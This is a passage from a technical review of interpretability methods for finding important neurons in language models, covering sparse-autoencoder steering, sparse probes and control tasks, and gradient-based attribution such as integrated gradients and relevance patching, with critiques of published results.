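If latents are the model's real concepts, turning one up should bring its concept into the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each layer studied. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one is low. SAEs did badly, and asking the model to include the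 concept worked best.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blamed the way Wu and colleagues had chosen the latents. Descriptions of latents are usually based on the texts that activate them, which may not show how the latents affect the model's output. One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma model fires on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately did not steer the text towards that concept, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. By contrast, turning up a latent in layer 22 whose direction points to "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

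Arad and colleagues therefore gave each latent an output score. They multiplied its effect on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and measured how strongly the model then favoured the words that the latent's direction points to. This takes one forward pass per latent. High output scores were common in the last third of the layers and rare in the first half, where latents mostly matched their input. Few latents did both. Filtering out latents with low output scores improved steering considerably, as the scores for Gemma-2-9B show:

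| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, unfiltered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with high output scores (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

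The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to Wu and colleagues' published scores. Relative to their own unfiltered run, the score rose by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also drops every concept whose latent fails the test, while the averages for the other methods include all the concepts. The gain is still real, and it came from testing each latent's causal effect, which SAE training does not do.

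Later results are similar. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the latents with adequate output scores, and took the best 50 matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. Their SAEs came close to LoRA but did worse than prompting, and the method needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is a suboptimal way to steer it. Latents that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour often work about as well as the top-ranked ones.

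A latent's selectivity may even be misleading. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small SAE on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about John and Mary, and found latents that fire when a particular person is the right answer. The latent for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the recipient as when he was the giver, but removing it lowered *F* by only 0.34. For "Jane", the ratio was 19 and the drop was 1.16. Across ten latents, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. Chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in eleven with so few latents, so this is weak evidence that more selective latents have smaller effects, but better evidence that selectivity can't replace an intervention.

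Munigety also removed fifteen of these latents together, and the model still gave the right answer 98% of the time. In sentences with a different construction ("it was John who handed …"), the latents still fired, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. An operator could still use them to detect which name the model represented internally, but could rely on them much less to change the answer.

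### Do SAEs find the model's own concepts?

Latents might still be better than raw activations for detecting concepts, even if they need a causal test before anyone uses them to steer. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to recognising logical entailment. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They then tested whether adding this SAE classifier to five standard methods that use raw activations would help a practitioner who chooses whichever method does best on validation data.

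With plenty of balanced data, the SAE version was selected on 14 tasks, but average accuracy on new data fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to be more useful when data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, but found no average improvement in any of these conditions. SAE classifiers often did worse than ordinary ones when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for example when they were in another language. One classifier for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent for objects and materials in scientific experiments.

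The sparsity penalty can distort the concepts that latents represent. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for plural nouns and another for the word "parents". If the direction for "parents" already includes the plural direction, the plural latent can stay at zero on that word, which lowers the penalty. This is called absorption, and it leaves a latent that appears to detect plurals but misses some that are hard to predict. In feature splitting, the dictionary divides one concept among several narrower latents, so silencing one leaves the others active. Arora and colleagues cite both problems, along with the error term, as reasons to keep using neurons.

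Korznikov and colleagues tested more directly whether SAEs recover the true directions. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. TopK did best, with 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore little evidence that an SAE has found the right latents. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, and they may include those that matter most for safety.

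In real models nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with partly random ones. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, they could move, but only within about 37 degrees of where they started. A third version kept the encoder random. On Gemma-2-2B, the version with limited movement nearly matched the fully trained SAEs:

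| Test | Fully trained | Limited movement | Fixed random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of descriptions in predicting when a latent fires | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

In the last test, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The dictionary with limited movement did at least as well as the trained one. But 37 degrees leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and dictionaries with fully fixed directions did clearly worse on two of the three tests for which the researchers report both kinds. The gap nearly vanished when they classified texts with the single best latent, where a fixed random decoder matched the trained SAE at 0.70. Among tens of thousands of latents,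 some will fit almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues explicitly present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

Dictionaries remain useful to an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for and so can't write down *F* or a contrast pair. Once both exist, ranking neurons directly avoids training a dictionary, dealing with its error term and translating its directions back into neurons. The *MIB* benchmark also found SAE latents no better than ordinary coordinates at locating known variables inside a model. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new kind of dictionary with the model's own neurons, measured before the down-projection.

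## Ranking neurons with probes

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a probe starts from a chosen behaviour, because someone has to label examples before training can begin. A search for refusal neurons would go as follows:

1. Run the model on a few thousand prompts and record every neuron's activation, either at one token or averaged over several.
2. Label each prompt by whether the model refused.
3. Fit a classifier to some of the examples and measure its accuracy on the rest.
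4. Rank the neurons by the absolute size of their weights in the classifier.

The usual classifier is logistic regression, which adds up the weighted activations and turns the sum into a probability:

*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. It happens outside the language model and needs no backward passes through it. Apart from generating replies to label, probing needs one forward pass per example, however many neurons the model has, so it meets Liu and colleagues' definition of cheap. Obtaining the labels takes the most resources. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) was an early attempt to rank individual neurons in this way.

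### Sparse probes

With 350,208 neurons and a few thousand labelled prompts, the classifier has far more weights than examples, so many different sets of weights will fit the training data perfectly. Sparse probing narrows the choice by allowing only *k* weights to be nonzero. Trying every combination is infeasible, since a single layer of Qwen3-4B contains about 7 × 10¹⁷ different sets of five neurons.

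Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, compared several shortcuts. The simplest ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between the two classes. Another adds an L1 penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

The L1 penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with nonzero weights are selected. It also shrinks the remaining weights, so Gurnee and colleagues train a new logistic regression on the selected neurons and use its accuracy on new data to judge how well those neurons predict the property. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) call this the L1-then-L2 protocol in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, because the second fit penalises squared weights (L2) instead.

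If ten neurons rise and fall together, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other nine, while an L2 penalty spreads the weight over all ten. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) combined the two penalties so that its probes could select groups of neurons as well as individual ones.

The toy network is an extreme case of similar neurons, since each of its five predicts the label perfectly by itself. Ranking them by difference in average activation gives the same order as the autoencoder's decoder weights: C first (4), then the inert neuron A (2), then B, the strongest driver, tied with D and E (1 each). Logistic regression with an L2 penalty produces weights in the same proportions. With an L1 penalty, only C keeps a nonzero weight, because a unit of weight on C moves the score four times as far as a unit on B. Researchers often rescale every neuron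 to the same spread first, but then all five tie and the L1 penalty gives no basis for choosing among them. None of these calculations uses *F*, so none can rank B higher for being the strongest driver.

Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probes to more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond to only one property, such as French text. The researchers then set single neurons to zero to test whether they had a causal effect on the model's predictions. In the smallest model, setting one French neuron to zero increased prediction error on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, the increase on French text was only 0.2%.

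The choice of negative examples matters as much as the choice of classifier. If a probe for "politician" is trained to separate politicians' names from random words, it may find a neuron that responds to people in general. If the negative examples are other people's names, it may still find one that responds to anything political. One neuron identified titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in the labelled data, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in ordinary text. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score.

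### When the probe learns the task itself

High accuracy may reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training probes on two tasks using ELMo, an older language model. In the first, the probe labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the second, the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo can't represent these random labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its label. Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal this memorisation, because the same words appear again.

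Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three do equally well on the real task, but the large probe can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

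*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that the control task is unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe can do well purely by memorising.

Later researchers have designed controls to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They compared the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random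 positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

A refusal probe could also score well just by recognising dangerous topics. A comparable control would give each topic a random label. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a linear probe with only a few neurons has little capacity to memorise. That is true once the neurons are fixed, but choosing the best few out of hundreds of thousands restores some of that capacity.

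### When the model doesn't use what the probe reads

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is present. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a way to check whether a model uses the information, by removing a property such as part of speech from the model's internal vectors and seeing whether its word predictions change. In its experiments, high probe accuracy did not imply that the model relied on the property.

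Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, took the question down to individual units. They used a multilingual version of BERT, an encoder model from Google, and "neuron" in their work means one of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output vector. They compared three ways of ranking the coordinates by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as tense or gender:

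- Linear uses the weights of a linear probe.
- Gaussian builds up a set greedily, adding whichever coordinate most improves a classifier that assumes bell-shaped distributions.
- Probeless uses only the difference between class averages, with no classifier.

Researchers usually judged a ranking by giving its top coordinates to the probe that had produced it and reporting the accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov instead tested each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier, and added reversed and random rankings, for 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In almost half of these, accuracy was highest with the normal rankings, lower with the random one and lowest with the reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking, so accuracy depended more on the classifier than on the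 neurons. The Gaussian classifier usually scored higher, but it was less selective, so some of its lead came from memorising words.

For the second half of the study they discarded the classifiers and changed the top-ranked coordinates inside BERT. Setting them to zero did very little. In most cases BERT's output stayed the same after the researchers had zeroed about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12. Moving the coordinates towards the other class worked better:

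new value = old value + α × (average for the other class − average for the current class)

The factor α is larger for coordinates near the top of the ranking. An intervention counts as a success if BERT predicts the same word with only the chosen attribute changed, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table gives the success rate in layer 2 at the point where changing more coordinates stopped raising it, with the number of coordinates changed in brackets.

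| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

Gaussian did best in the probing tests with small sets of neurons but came last here. The information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but a ranking that is good at finding one can be poor at finding the other.

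The success of Probeless is less convincing because the intervention shifts each coordinate in proportion to the difference between class averages. Probeless picks the coordinates where that difference is largest, so changing them alters the vector most. Probeless also caused more unwanted errors than the other two methods.

### Probing first and intervening afterwards

A natural approach is to select candidate neurons with a probe, then test them with an intervention. Several recent studies do this, but they differ in what they intervene on.

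Blicharz and Grunwald looked for units in BERT that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. The 9,216 units they considered were again coordinates of layer outputs. They trained probes on 7,500 texts for each of six text generators. For each generator, they repeated the L1 selection 15 times on different splits of the data, and 45 to 62 units were selected in at least 80% of the runs. Probes restricted to these units were 86.5–97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5–98.8% for probes that used all 9,216.

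They then replaced the values of the units selected in each run (53 to 92 of them) in a human text with those from an AI text. A separate probe that uses all 9,216 units changed its classification to "AI" for 1–8% of the human texts, 10 to 16 times as often as when they replaced random units. Setting the selected units to their averages lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five generators and by 1.06 for the sixth. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is easy to add but hard to remove, because thousands of other units also carry it.

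They also argue that mere correlates could not have flipped so many verdicts, but this test does not measure whether BERT uses the units. The researchers edited the recorded activations and gave them to the probe without recomputing any of BERT's later layers. The probe's score changes by the sum of each edited unit's weight times the change in its value, so the probe's weights determine every flip. Units that predict the label tend to have large weights in any probe trained on the same data, so editing them will flip more verdicts than editing random units, whether or not BERT uses them.

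Diera and Scherp (2026) acknowledge the same limitation in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* They measured effects on their probes and make no claim about the words the models would produce. They trained the probes to recognise synonyms, antonyms, more general terms and more specific terms, then used the probes' weights to select 256 or 296 of 32,768 SAE latents for each relation. On Llama 3.1 8B, injecting a relation's latents into sentences about unrelated words raised the share that the probe assigned to that relation by 66–79 percentage points. Zeroing the latents in sentences that expressed the relation changed the probe's answer from right to wrong in 24–62% of cases. On GPT-2, the figures were at most 9 percentage points and 14%, respectively.

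A third study, by contrast, intervened on the model and read its answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six models for neurons associated with hallucination, meaning plausible but false answers. They asked each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. As input to the probe they used each neuron's share of its layer's output:

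share = length of (activation × the neuron's down-projection column) / length of the layer's whole output

An L1 penalty selected fewer than one in a thousand neurons, which was about 35 in Gemma-3-4B. A probe on those neurons detected false answers to new trivia questions with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for a probe on the same number of random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers under pressure and comply with harmful requests. The trend was not always steady, and the researchers suggest that large factors push the activations outside their normal range. The result is evidence that the neurons affect compliance as a group, but it doesn't show which of them are responsible.

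Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Their probes also detected hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions for the ordinary Gemma. The choice of neurons was less reliable. Of the 22 selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron the probe had left out, and none was selected on all three datasets. The selections overlapped only moderately when the researchers resampled the training data, and at most a quarter of the chosen neurons stayed at the top when they switched from L1 to L2 regularization.

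Silencing the nine neurons for trivia lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues call this a statistically significant causal effect, but there are two reasons to doubt that. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, which is more than half of the drop. And silencing neurons that drive hallucination should raise accuracy. It may have fallen because Cavus and colleagues kept neurons with either positive or negative weights, while Gao and colleagues kept only those whose activity predicted a false answer. On the medical model, silencing seven neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, even though the probe that selected them was better than the trivia probe (AUROC 0.96). A probe's accuracy is therefore a doubtful guide to how much the neurons it selects affect the model's behaviour.

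| Study | Units tested together | Where the effect appeared | Units tested singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blicharz and Grunwald | 53–92 coordinates | a second probe | one per run |
| Diera and Scherp | 256 or 296 SAE latents | the probe | none |
| Gao and colleagues | under 0.1% of neurons | the model's answers | none |
| Cavus and colleagues | 9 and 7 neurons | the model's answers | none |

We don't know how many of the probe-chosen units survived, because none of the four teams tested all of its units one at a time, and a group can pass even if most of its members are like neuron A. Blicharz and Grunwald came closest by also patching a single selected unit in each run, but they judged the effect by the second probe, not by BERT's output. Cavus and colleagues name two neurons that recurred across datasets and models as the obvious candidates for testing alone.

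### Probes as monitors

This matters little to an operator who only wants a warning that a model is about to refuse, hallucinate or deceive. In the toy network, A detects plural subjects perfectly even though it has no effect on the output. A linear probe also takes almost no extra compute to run, because the model computes the activations anyway.

A probe used for monitoring doesn't need to be sparse. Blicharz and Grunwald tested their probes on text from generator families left out of training. Probes on 91 to 125 selected units were 76–94% accurate, while probes on all 9,216 units were 89–99.7% accurate. Selecting a few neurons helps with editing the model, but here it made detection worse.

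The main risk for a monitor is that the correlation may not hold on new inputs. Cavus and colleagues' trivia probe worked well on biomedical questions (AUROC 0.87), but their biomedical probe was much weaker on trivia (0.63). Gao and colleagues tested their probes on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. Rounded accuracy was at least 96% on Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, but only 43% on Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than both guessing and a probe on random neurons (51%).

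## Ranking neurons by gradients

Probes are trained on labels without using *F*, so a neuron with no effect on the output can still rank near the top. Gradient methods use a backward pass from *F* to estimate every neuron's effect on it at once.

### From slopes to patches

The simplest score is the gradient itself, ∂*F*/∂*a*, which is the slope of *F* with respect to one neuron's activation. A slope takes no account of how active the neuron is. If two neurons both have a slope of 0.5, but one has an activation of 0.01 and the other an activation of 4, they get the same score, although the second contributes far more to *F*. Multiplying the slope by the activation fixes this:

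gradient × activation = *a* × ∂*F*/∂*a*

The product estimates how far *F* would fall if the neuron's activation went to zero. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces the zero with *a*′, the neuron's activation on the counterfactual prompt. It uses a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats *F* as a straight line around the current activation:

*F*(*a*′) ≈ *F*(*a*) + (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*F*/∂*a*

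Rearranging gives an estimate of the patching effect:

*F*(*a*) − *F*(*a*′) ≈ (*a* − *a*′) × ∂*F*/∂*a*

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 after "The keys on the table" and 1 after "The key on the table", and the logit difference between "are" and "is" has a slope of 0.5 with respect to that activation. The estimated effect is (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.5. A neuron scores zero if its activation is the same on both prompts or if the slope is zero.

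Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) state in *RelP* that ranking neurons by gradients takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many neurons the model has. For 16 pairs on Qwen3-4B, that is 48 passes, while patching every neuron in turn would take millions.

### Saturation

The straight-line assumption fails where *F* levels off, and the toy network shows how badly. Its activations are all zero on the counterfactual, so attribution patching and gradient × activation give the same scores for this network. The last two columns below give the results of methods that try to correct the problem.

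| Neuron | Real drop in *F* when patched alone | Attribution patching, slope at the original | Attribution patching, slope at the counterfactual | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 15 | 7 | 7 |

On the original prompt, C is past the point where *F* responds to it, so its slope and score are both zero, even though patching it has a real effect. Researchers call such a neuron saturated. Taking the slope at the counterfactual, where C is zero, overestimates the effect instead. The slope there is 2, and the formula extends it over all four units of activation, giving a score of 8.

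D and E, which back each other up, also have zero slope on the original prompt. Their scores correctly predict that patching either one alone does nothing, but not that patching both lowers *F* by 2. At the counterfactual, neither is active and each has a slope of 2. That slope correctly measures how much *F* would rise if one of them became active alone, but not the effect of patching them on the original prompt. Adding the two scores counts the same 2 points twice.

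Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the estimates in real models, using 100 pairs of sentences like the one about John and Mary. They swapped the two names to make the counterfactual, then compared the estimates with the effects of actual patching. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates were no use for predicting those effects. Estimates are also poor in the residual stream, where activations are large and normalisation makes the response nonlinear. However, these tests patched a layer's whole output vector. Patching one neuron disturbs the model much less, so a linear approximation is probably more accurate for a single neuron than these figures suggest.

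### Integrated gradients

Since the slope at either end can mislead, integrated gradients (IG) averages it over the whole way from one to the other:

IG score = (*a* − *a*′) × average of ∂*F*/∂*a* along the path

A point on the path is *a*′ + α(*a* − *a*′), where α runs from 0 to 1. In the toy network, all five activations move together from zero to their original values. C reaches 1 after a quarter of the path, so its slope is 2 for that quarter and 0 for the rest. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation difference of 4 gives 2, the correct effect. For D, the slope falls steadily from 2 to 0 as E's activation rises, so its average is 1.

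The scores of all five neurons add up to 7, exactly the difference in *F* between the two prompts. This is the sum property, and neither version of attribution patching has it. In practice, a computer approximates the average using a finite number of steps, each of which needs its own backward pass. With ten steps, taking the slope at the end of each, the toy scores come to 3, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.9. They add up to 6.4, which is 0.6 less than the difference in *F*.

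Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed IG in 2017 to attribute a network's output to its inputs. As Arora and colleagues explain, later researchers adapted it to internal units in several ways that don't all keep the sum property:

- Conductance moves the model's inputs along the path. At each step, it multiplies a neuron's slope by the change in that neuron's activation during the step.
- IG-inputs also moves the inputs, but it averages the slopes first and multiplies the result by the neuron's total change.
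- IG-activations leaves the inputs alone and moves the internal activations directly.

Conductance and IG-inputs can disagree if a neuron's activation changes unevenly along the path. Suppose the activation stays at zero for the first half, where the slope of *F* with respect to it is 2, and rises to 1 in the second half, where that slope is 0. Conductance gives the neuron a score of 0, because the slope was 0 whenever the activation was changing. IG-inputs gives it a score of 1. Arora and colleagues consider conductance the most principled of the three methods, but recent benchmarks don't include it.

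The scores also depend on which neurons move together. If only one neuron moves and the rest stay at their original values, the integral equals the true patching effect. In the toy network, that would reproduce the column of real drops, which adds up to 5 instead of 7. But it would take several backward passes per neuron, and a single forward pass can measure the same effect. IG saves computation only if many neurons move along the same path, and then each neuron's score depends on how the others change.

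### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, aims for the accuracy of IG with a single backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues and Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time. The forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass, the method treats parts of the model's nonlinear operations as constants:

- In a normalisation step, the number that divides the vector is a constant.
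- In attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others are constants.
- In an activation function, the ratio of output to input is a constant.
- Where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the method halves the gradient.

The rest works like attribution patching, with the modified gradient in place of the true one. For C on the original prompt, min(C, 1) turns an input of 4 into an output of 1, so the ratio is 1/4. *F* contains twice this output, so the modified slope is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 and the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The rules help because the ratio of output to input is the average slope between zero and the current activation, which IG has to measure step by step.

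The halving rule prevents double counting. Suppose a neuron's activation is the product of 3 and 2, and both factors grow in proportion to the layer's input. Multiplying each factor by its slope gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which add up to 12, so halving each product brings the total back to the actual activation of 6. The same rule gives D and E scores of 1 each. All the toy scores match those from IG because the counterfactual activations are zero. Arora and colleagues prove the sum property for a zero baseline, but the two methods can differ with other baselines.

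On GPT-2 Large's feed-forward outputs, RelP raised the correlation with actual patching from 0.006 to 0.956. It also beat attribution patching on the other seven models that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried, though its lead was smaller for attention outputs. In their agreement test on Pythia-70M, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step IG. But when Arora and colleagues ranked connections between whole attention heads and feed-forward layers on the *MIB* benchmark, RelP and attribution patching had the same average error (0.08), just ahead of IG-inputs (0.10). RelP needs a suitable rule for each type of layer, so a new architecture may require new rules.

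### What the sum property can't guarantee

A theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) seems to undermine any method with the sum property. It covers methods that score a model's input features and satisfy both the sum property and linearity. Linearity means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP, another widely used method, meet both conditions.

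A user who sees only the scores may want to know whether slightly raising one feature would raise or lower the output. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, no method of inferring this from the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

In a model with one feature, if the baseline is 0 and the current value is 4, the sum property forces the score to be *f*(4) − *f*(0). Functions with the same values at 0 and 4 therefore get the same score, even though some are rising at 4, some are falling and some are flat. C is flat at its current value, so raising its activation further has no effect, even though its IG score is 2. The plain gradient correctly predicts this, although it was misleading about patching C.

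The theorem concerns inputs, but one can treat the neurons' activations as inputs to the rest of the network. It is then a reason not to use an IG score to predict the effect of turning a neuron up, as Gao and colleagues did with their hallucination neurons. The theorem is much less relevant to patching. It assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, whereas patching moves a neuron exactly to the baseline. The guarantee it rules out would also have to hold in the worst case over many possible models, while an interpretability researcher can run the particular model they are studying.

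Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in practice, on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They recommend defining the question precisely and evaluating the model repeatedly, which for neurons means intervening on them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. For example, neurons D and E each have an IG score of 1, but they would have the same scores if each independently added 1 to *F*, so you can't tell from the scores that either neuron alone is enough.

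### Knowledge neurons

The best-known neurons found with IG are the "knowledge neurons" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons that express individual facts in a version of BERT with 36,864 feed-forward neurons. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", *F* was the probability of "Dublin". The path ran from zero to each neuron's actual activation in 20 steps.

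The researchers kept every neuron that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. Some of these might respond to the wording or syntax of the prompt, so they repeated the search on an average of about nine paraphrases of each fact and kept only the neurons found for most of the paraphrases.

This left about four neurons per fact, a number that reflects the method, since Dai and colleagues adjusted the sharing threshold until the average fell between two and five. The effects of changing these neurons' activations are better evidence. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When they selected neurons by activation alone, both interventions changed the probability by less than 2%.

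Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. BERT had to match a noun with either a singular word ("this" or "that") or a plural one ("these" or "those"). The search found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. It found the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Silencing that neuron also made BERT less likely to use other plural words that were not in the search, such as "both" and "several".

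It had the same effect on "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues infer from this that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. Silencing the neurons also seldom changed BERT's decision. In the four sets of sentences they report, its preference for the correct form fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. They conclude that feed-forward neurons store patterns of word use, which don't amount to knowledge of grammar or facts.

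The two teams agree that IG found a few neurons that shift the probability of a particular word. A 29% drop in that probability may not change the answer. If "Dublin" falls from 0.60 to 0.43, it is still the most likely word unless another word was already close. Attribution scores can't show what the neurons store, because *F* is only the probability of a word on a given prompt. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) nevertheless used the activity of such neurons to judge whether a model was recalling a fact while reasoning. It assumed that the same neurons express a fact in every context, which a search over paraphrases doesn't establish.

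### Are gradients task-agnostic?

Whether gradients pick out the same neurons for every task, as Liu and colleagues argue, depends on two choices that the researcher makes.

Ranking neurons by gradients first requires choosing which number to differentiate. A neuron that raises every logit by 1 doesn't change the difference between two logits, but it adds 5 to the sum of the five highest. The model's average prediction error on ordinary text would be more general still, since neurons that help with any kind of prediction would affect it.

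The second is the baseline. Suppose the toy network had a sixth neuron, G, with an activation of 5 on both prompts, and that each unit of G added 1 to *F*. G would score 5 and rank first with a baseline of zero, but score 0 with the counterfactual as the baseline. The first score is correct in that zeroing G would lower *F* by 5. But G contributes nothing to the difference between the two prompts, and a neuron like it could rank highly for many behaviours.

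| Study | Number differentiated | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues; Niu and colleagues | probability of one word | zero |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, names | difference between two logits | counterfactual prompt |
| Arora and colleagues, agreement | difference between two logits | counterfactual prompt; zero in a second test |
| Arora and colleagues, state capitals | sum of the five highest logits | zero |
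| Liu and colleagues, comparison of methods | refusal score minus compliance score | zero for gradient × activation; not stated for IG |

None of these studies took the gradient of a general loss. The combination used for state capitals is the least specific. Even a zero baseline can give specific results if the metric is narrow enough. In Dai and colleagues' study, two facts with different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of only 0.09 neurons when neurons were ranked by gradients, compared with 1.92 out of about four when they were ranked by activation.

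Liu and colleagues' own comparison doesn't fit their description either, because they differentiated the refusal metric itself. The gradient method closest to theirs is attribution patching, which their tests also left out. Their score for a neuron is

*c* × (*a*′ − *a*)

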